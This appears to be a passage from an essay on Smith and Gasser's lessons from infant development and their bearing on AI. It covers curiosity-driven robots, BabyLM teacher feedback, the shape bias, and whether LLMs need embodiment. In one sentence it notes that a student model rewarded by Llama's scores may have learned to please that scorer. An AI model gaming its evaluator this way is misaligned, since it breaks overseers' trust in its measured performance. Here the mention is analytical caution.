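In the fourth lesson, Smith and Gasser ask how a learner who doesn't know what there is to learn can still learn it without anyone choosing for it. They answer with two studies of infants.

In the first, Daniela Corbetta and Esther Thelen followed four babies week by week for three months as they learned to reach. The babies started with different problems. Some hardly lifted their arms and had to learn to raise them, while others flapped constantly and had to learn to calm their arms and bring their hands to the middle. As Smith and Gasser describe it, an attractive toy excited each baby into all sorts of useless movements until a hand hit the toy by chance. After that, the baby more often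 repeated the movements that had led to contact. Over the weeks, all four arrived at much the same way of reaching by different routes.

In the second study, an experimenter lays a baby of about 3 months on her back and ties a ribbon from her ankle to a mobile above her. Her first kicks are spontaneous, but they make the mobile jiggle, and harder kicks make it jiggle more. Within a few minutes she kicks more than babies do when they look at a mobile that doesn't move. Babies smile and laugh while the mobile is connected, and often get angry when the experimenter disconnects it.

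Smith and Gasser draw a lesson for engineers from the reaching study. They write that a system with several senses that can teach each other "only needs to be set in motion", even randomly, to discover both tasks and solutions.

The examples in "Six Lessons from Babies" suggest that learning takes more than a physical world and undirected exploration. The babies wanted the toy, and they found touching it rewarding enough to repeat. Evolution gave them that desire and that sense of reward, and a robot would have to get both from its designers. It is also unusually easy to discover that kicking moves the mobile, because almost any kick works. Learning to reach took weeks. The reaching study had only four babies and no comparison group, so it describes how they learned but can't establish that the early flailing was necessary.

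### From random movement to curiosity

Random movement also becomes impractical as the body gets more complicated. If each joint can take just three positions, two joints give 9 combinations and 20 joints give about 3.5 billion, without counting sequences of movements. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, make the same point about robots and animated figures with 200 to 300 ways of moving. They mention a common view that babies cope because their muscles work in groups and their eyesight starts out blurred, which leaves far less to explore at first. On this view, exploration works because the baby starts out immature, which is Smith and Gasser's second lesson.

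Machine-learning researchers have another remedy, called intrinsic motivation or curiosity. The program gets a reward for finding something new, making a wrong prediction, or getting better at predicting. A program rewarded for wrong predictions can get stuck watching something it will never predict, such as static on a television. Rewarding improvement in prediction helps with this problem.

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, tested curiosity on a simulated robot with two wheels, an arm with two joints, a tiny camera and 16 touch sensors. It had to obey commands such as "push red cube". In simplified notation, the robot learned to choose actions that made this quantity as small as possible:

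$$G(a_t) = -D_{KL}\big[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big] - r(s_t,a_t) - \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(a_t)\big)$$

The first term is curiosity. The estimates *p* and *q* describe the robot's situation before and after it senses the result of an action, and *D* measures how far they differ. The second term is the reward for carrying out the command, and the third is the variety of the robot's movements. All three have minus signs, so the robot looks for surprises, rewards and variety. Meanwhile, the part of the network that makes predictions learns to reduce *D*, so familiar results gradually stop being surprising.

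Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The researchers trained ten robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120. With curiosity, the robots succeeded at 85.1% of the untrained commands on average. Without it, they reached 41%, and needed twice as much training to reach 80.8%.

The researchers removed only the curiosity term, so the slower robots still had an incentive to vary their movements. The comparison is therefore a fair test of "only needs to be set in motion", and it suggests that undirected movement can work but wastes a lot of time. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity isn't strictly necessary. All their robots also had help that Smith and Gasser's sentence leaves out. They got a reward for obeying, and a tutor's voice named any of the possible goals whenever they achieved it. The robot had only two wheels and two arm joints, so it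 had far fewer movements to search through than a human hand does. Dupoux and colleagues say that uses of curiosity in real robotics remain limited.

Smith doubts that curiosity is the only motive for learning. At the 2022 workshop described in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, she said that theories resting on a single motive had proved too simple. Children also keep going back to familiar objects, which seems to reinforce what they have learned and keep them from forgetting it. A program that moves on from whatever it can predict would not return to familiar objects in this way.

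### Who chooses what to learn from?

At the same workshop, someone asked Smith what would happen if AI systems received the data that infants' behaviour produces. She replied that people had already tried this and that it helped. But she said that learning from such data is not the same as having a general ability to produce useful data through one's own behaviour.

Smith developed the idea in her 2023 NeurIPS talk. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), her first principle was that the learner controls the input. In both Indiana and Chennai, babies under five months tended to look at simple high-contrast edges, such as those of windows, countertops and ceiling fans. She proposed that people learn quickly from little data because the same internal processes produce the data and learn from it. If so, collecting better data for a machine would give it only part of this advantage.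 This is still a theory, which she presented as a subject for further research.

Dupoux and colleagues turn this into a criticism of AI as a whole. In their account, a child switches freely between watching, trying things out and following instructions, whereas engineers collect an AI model's data, set its goals, decide when one kind of training ends and the next begins, and check the results. They say that learning has been "outsourced" to these engineers, and that a model learns essentially nothing once it is in use.

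They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M selects which of them runs and on what data, using signals such as uncertainty and prediction error. System M would not learn during the machine's life. A slower process modelled on evolution would set it, along with the starting state of the other two, by running millions of simulated lifetimes and keeping what worked. They call this a blueprint and think broad autonomous learning is probably decades away.

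This is close in spirit to the fourth lesson, and Smith took part in the workshop that fed into the paper. But Dupoux and colleagues cite the 2005 article only once, to support a different idea, that critical periods, when a part of the brain is especially ready to change, act like a schedule for the learning rate. The closest the article comes to this idea is its discussion of kittens and owls whose senses developed in the wrong order.

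Reinforcement learning already addresses some of their criticism. A language model that learns to program by writing code, running it and getting a score is learning from data it produced. Robots do this too. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains a VLA on demonstrations, experts' corrections and the robot's own attempts, and estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. On the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

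These agents find solutions that nobody showed them, but Smith and Gasser wanted exploration to discover the tasks as well. Engineers still do most of that work. They choose the problems, write the scoring rule and decide when training stops. Some programs generate their own practice problems at the limit of their ability, but people still design the space those problems come from. An agent can also explore within a single job by trying something, reading the error message and trying again, but it can't use what it learned on the next job unless it saves notes or someone retrains it.

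Dupoux and colleagues are therefore right about how AI systems learn in 2026. It is less clear that this limits what they can do, since engineers can supply good tasks in enormous numbers. Any such limit should matter most where nobody can prepare the tasks in advance, as in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even there, Figure made its largest gain by buying more recordings of other people.

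## Social partners and language

A baby's parents react to what she does, unlike the recordings of people that Figure's robots learned from. Smith and Gasser's last two lessons are about what she gets from these reactions and from the language her parents speak.

### A face instead of a mobile

Smith and Gasser reimagine the mobile experiment with a mother's face in place of the mobile and eye contact in place of the ribbon. When the baby looks at her mother, the mother looks back, smiles and makes a sound that rises in pitch, and when the baby coos, the mother coos too. The baby's sounds and expressions then become livelier and more varied, much as her kicks did, and she can learn which responses go with each.

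Young babies alternate between excitement and calm, and a mother, unlike a mobile, fits her behaviour around this rhythm so that the exchange resembles a conversation. At first she alone keeps it going, but the baby gradually starts to take part. Parents also copy the sounds their babies make, and the babies then repeat them. Since parents tend to copy the sounds they take to be meaningful, this cycle moves the baby's babble towards the sounds of their language.

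Later, parents match their words to their movements. In a study by Hanako Yoshida and Smith, one parent showed a child a toy tape measure and said "See, you pullllllll it", stretching the word to last as long as the pull. While winding the tape back in, the parent said "round" once for each turn. This is the time-locked correlation of the first lesson, but here the parent creates it for the child. Yoshida and Smith saw both English- and Japanese-speaking parents do this.

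Most of this evidence comes from watching families. It shows that parents give this kind of help, but not how well a child would learn without it.

### A language model with a teacher

The 2025 round of the BabyLM competition included a new track in which a student model could learn from a teacher. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the call for entries, described two ways of doing this. In one, a network trained on conversations between children and caregivers predicts whether a parent would react to the student's sentence with a communicative response, and rewards sentences that would not need one. In the other, a larger model corrects the student's writing, and the student learns to prefer the corrected version.

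The student could read at most 100 million different words, including anything the teacher wrote, and write no more than 100 million of its own. It could not see the teacher's internal workings or word probabilities. The largest permitted teacher was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

The winning entry, described in *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), used storytelling. The student first learned to predict the next word in the usual way, then wrote 331,200 short stories from the same fairy-tale opening. Llama scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The student was rewarded for high scores and, to a lesser degree, for length.

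A student that had seen 90 million words, plus a million more during the feedback stage, wrote higher-scoring stories than one that had seen 500 million words without feedback. But Llama was used both to give the rewards and to measure the improvement, so the student may partly have learned to write what Llama scores highly. When a student that had seen only 20 million words got the feedback, its stories grew longer but still scored almost zero. The method needed a student that could already write a little, whereas a parent can start a "conversation" with a baby who knows no words.

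The gains were mostly limited to storytelling. Accuracy at tracking objects in a text rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, but most other test scores hardly changed. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported an overall average of 37.6 for the winner, against 43.5 for the best model trained on text alone, and concluded that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary training. That comparison is a little unfair because the text-only model had a better design. A text-only model with the winner's design, GPT-2, scored 36.2.

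Llama's scores also provide less than a parent does, since Llama never changed the task to suit the student. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development for Contingent Multi-Turn Interaction*, tried something closer to scaffolding. The "zone of proximal development" is the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not alone. Their teacher model rewrote the student's replies in a conversation, and training on these rewrites made the student more grammatical and cohesive. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level brought little further improvement. This is discouraging for the fifth lesson, which attributes much of the benefit of a partner to such adjustments, although models this small may be too weak to gain from them.

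### Is human feedback a kind of scaffolding?

Commercial LLMs also learn from people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer. The LLM then learns to write answers that this network scores highly. As when a parent copies a baby's babble, a more capable partner picks out the better of the learner's own attempts.

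A baby has social partners from birth, but an LLM usually gets human feedback only after training on something like ten trillion words. The raters also see only finished answers, whereas a parent can help during a task by holding the other end of the tape measure, slowing down, or taking over the hard part and later handing it back. The baby's reaction affects what the parent does next.

### Why words don't resemble things

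In the sixth lesson, Smith and Gasser say they think it helps a baby that the sounds of words are arbitrary. She can't learn anything about dogs from the sound of "dog", and "dig" sounds similar but has an unrelated meaning. Their view is puzzling because a baby who learns by seeing, touching and moving might be expected to do best with a language like pantomime, in which signs resemble what they mean.

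They support this with an experiment by the psychologist Judy DeLoache. An experimenter uses a picture or a model of a room to show a child where a toy is hidden in the room. According to Smith and Gasser, 2-year-olds do better with a picture than with a scale model, and better with a simplified model than with an accurate one. They conclude that too much similarity between a symbol and what it stands for makes the connection harder to learn.

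This overstates the result. DeLoache and Sharon write in *Symbols and Similarity* that physical similarity generally has a powerful positive effect on young children's use of a scale model, but their 2½-year-olds did worse when the two spaces looked identical.

DeLoache also explains the difficulty differently. A child has to think of the model both as an interesting object and as a symbol of something else, which DeLoache calls dual representation. In *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models* (2000), DeLoache found that putting the model behind a window made the task easier for 2½-year-olds. The window made the model less prominent as an object without making it look less like the room. In another experiment, children of this age did much better when they believed a machine had shrunk the room. They then had no symbol to interpret, since they took the model to be the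 room itself.

Words may be easy to use as symbols because they aren't interesting to play with. That would be a reason for symbols to be dull, but not necessarily for them to be arbitrary.

### From single names to the shape bias

Smith and Gasser have better evidence that names change how children learn. After their first word, at around 12 months, children add new ones slowly for six months or more. Between 18 and 20 months, most speed up to between four and nine a day, and often need only one example to know what else a name covers. Smith and Gasser explain this in four steps:

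1. The child learns individual names, such as "ball" for several balls and "cup" for several cups.
2. She learns what each name covers: balls are round, and cups are cup-shaped.
3. She generalises across names: solid objects that share a name usually share a shape.
4. When she hears a new name for an object, she pays attention to its shape, and so learns the name faster.

The third step gives her the shape bias, the tendency to extend a new object name to things of the same shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tried to produce this bias early. They recruited 16 children aged 17 months and trained eight of them in seven weekly play sessions. The children learned four made-up names, such as "zup", each for two objects with the same shape but different colours and textures.

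Over eight weeks, the trained children learned an average of 41.4 object names, compared with 13.8 for the untrained children. The researchers had taught only four names, so nearly all of the difference came from words the children picked up elsewhere. The two groups did not differ in how many words other than object names they learned.

However, parents reported these vocabularies, and those who had watched the training might have started teaching names at home. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 24 children and six weekly sessions. One group had the original training, one played with the same objects without hearing names, and one learned names for groups of objects that matched in colour or texture. The table shows how often children chose the object of the same shape, which they would do 33% of the time by guessing.

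| Training | New examples of the trained categories | Entirely new objects and names |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: names for shapes | 88% | 70% |
| First experiment: no training | 36% | 34% |
| Second experiment: names for shapes | 66% | 65% |
| Second experiment: same objects, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Second experiment: names for colours and textures | chose by the trained property, 67% | 34% |

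The children who heard no names learned to attend to shape in the objects they knew, but not in new ones. Only the children who learned names for shapes attended to shape in new objects too, and by the last weeks they knew more object names than either of the other groups. So names seem to add something that playing with objects doesn't, though with eight children in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

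Later work gives this account mixed support. In *Late talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities*, Zuniga-Montanez and Krott (2024) gave similar training to late talkers, children of about two and a half whose vocabulary was behind for their age. The children extended the trained names by shape but did not do the same with unfamiliar names, so they reached the second step but not the third. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirms that the bias exists but finds strong signs that journals favoured positive results. It also finds no change with age, although the studies' methods differ so much that a real change could be hard to detect. *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, a review of three decades of this research, is more favourable and reports that the bias predicts later vocabulary growth.

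### How labels can pull similar things apart

Smith and Gasser take their explanation of why arbitrary words help from the psychologist Eliana Colunga. Things in different categories often look alike, so a child's mental representations of them overlap. Attaching names that don't overlap makes the representations easier to tell apart. Names with nothing in common are called orthogonal, a term from geometry for vectors at right angles.

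The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Colunga. Suppose that **a** and **b** represent how a cup and a bowl look. Both vectors have length 1, and their similarity is 0.8. We now append a label of length 1 to each, **m** for "cup" and **n** for "bowl". The combined vectors each have length √2, so their similarity is:

$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{n}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}}=\frac{0.8+\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{n}}{2}$$

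If the labels are orthogonal, **m** · **n** is 0 and the similarity between the objects falls to 0.4. If the labels are 0.8 similar, it stays at 0.8, so the names don't help separate the objects. For two cups that look 0.8 similar and share a label, the similarity rises to 0.9. Orthogonal names therefore make members of the same category more alike and members of different categories less alike.

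This arithmetic doesn't explain how a child gets from separate categories to a general rule about shape. Smith and Gasser rely on Colunga's simulations for that step. In these, neural networks that normally formed such rules failed to when the labels overlapped. Smith and Gasser cite this work as in preparation and give no figures, so the idea is promising but has little published support in the article.

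Smith and Gasser also suggest that orthogonal words make grammar possible, since a speaker has to keep several words in mind at once without mixing them up. Words would then work as pointers to concepts, which people can combine "without making direct reference to their meanings". They think that planning, logic and mathematics may ultimately come from this.

An LLM has orthogonal labels from the start, because software divides its training text into words and pieces of words and gives each a separate number. The word "dig" is therefore initially no closer to "dog" than to "spade".

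### Starting with language

Unlike the child in the article, an LLM starts with language. Malik used this difference in his 2021 *Response on "Foundation Models"* to argue against treating LLMs as the basis for all AI research. He quoted Smith and Gasser's definition of the embodiment hypothesis and their claim that starting as a baby is crucial. He called LLMs "castles in the air", useful but with no sensorimotor grounding. He thought AI that neglected perception, action and everyday physics was unlikely to become "wide", and said that LLMs had so far shown their power only in narrow settings.

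But Malik also wrote that AI need not "slavishly mimic the course of human baby development". This concedes a lot, because the passage he had just quoted is one of the main supports for the necessity reading. He still holds that AI needs contact with the physical world, but not that it has to develop as a child does.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, suggest why starting with text might work. Few people could invent number words, but anyone who learns a language with number words gets them ready-made. In their view, a vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions, which generations of speakers have worked out and compressed into words. A powerful enough learner predicting text will recover much of this structure, including how things look and what causes what, because knowing it makes the next word easier to predict.

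Lupyan and colleagues draw part of their evidence from deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language. These children have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others think. Some neuroscientists object that the brain's language areas are not active during many kinds of thinking. Lupyan and colleagues reply that people may need language to develop an ability but not to use it afterwards. People who lose language after a stroke, for example, show no marked difficulty in understanding other minds. The most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds, but they don't report such a comparison.

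Their argument also allows bodies a role. The people who created these abstractions could see, touch and move, so an LLM may depend on their embodied experience.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having motivation, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since LLMs already predict text extremely well. The other three require an environment that responds consistently and some outside standard of better and worse, but they argue that a digital environment can supply both. Their example is an agent that sells code online, checks what earns money and does more of it.

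This keeps the interaction in Smith and Gasser's hypothesis but removes the sensing and moving. But much of the conclusion follows from the definition. When critics say that a feel for the physical world requires a body, Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence doesn't require such a feel. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire that feel. They also expected artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, an expectation that looks doubtful after two mathematical results of December 2026.

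*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic posted a paper on December 2, signed by its LLM Claude, that settles the decades-old question of whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes six papers dated December 4 in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly, and the main result has a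 proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

Developers train systems like these on images, human ratings and problems with checkable answers as well as text. But the systems have no infancy, and they don't need a body to do mathematics. A proof checker provides the kind of outside standard that Ma and Narayanan have in mind. Malik's description of LLMs as narrow no longer fits, and a counterexample that settles a decades-old problem is hard to call uninventive.

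Smith and Gasser's own account of the benefits of language helps explain this success. They write that language gives children access to what other people know, sorts the world into categories for them, and may make symbolic reasoning possible. The second point is close to Lupyan and colleagues' argument, and if the third is right, a system rich in language should do well at mathematics. They add that verbal knowledge is especially useful where children can have no direct experience, and nobody has direct experience of mathematical objects such as four-dimensional spheres.

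They also say that such knowledge may lack the richness of experience, which supports Malik on physical skill. Robots built on language models still fail at many household chores. In the article, words point to concepts that a child has largely formed by seeing and handling things. Smith and Gasser did not consider a learner that gets its concepts from other people's words.
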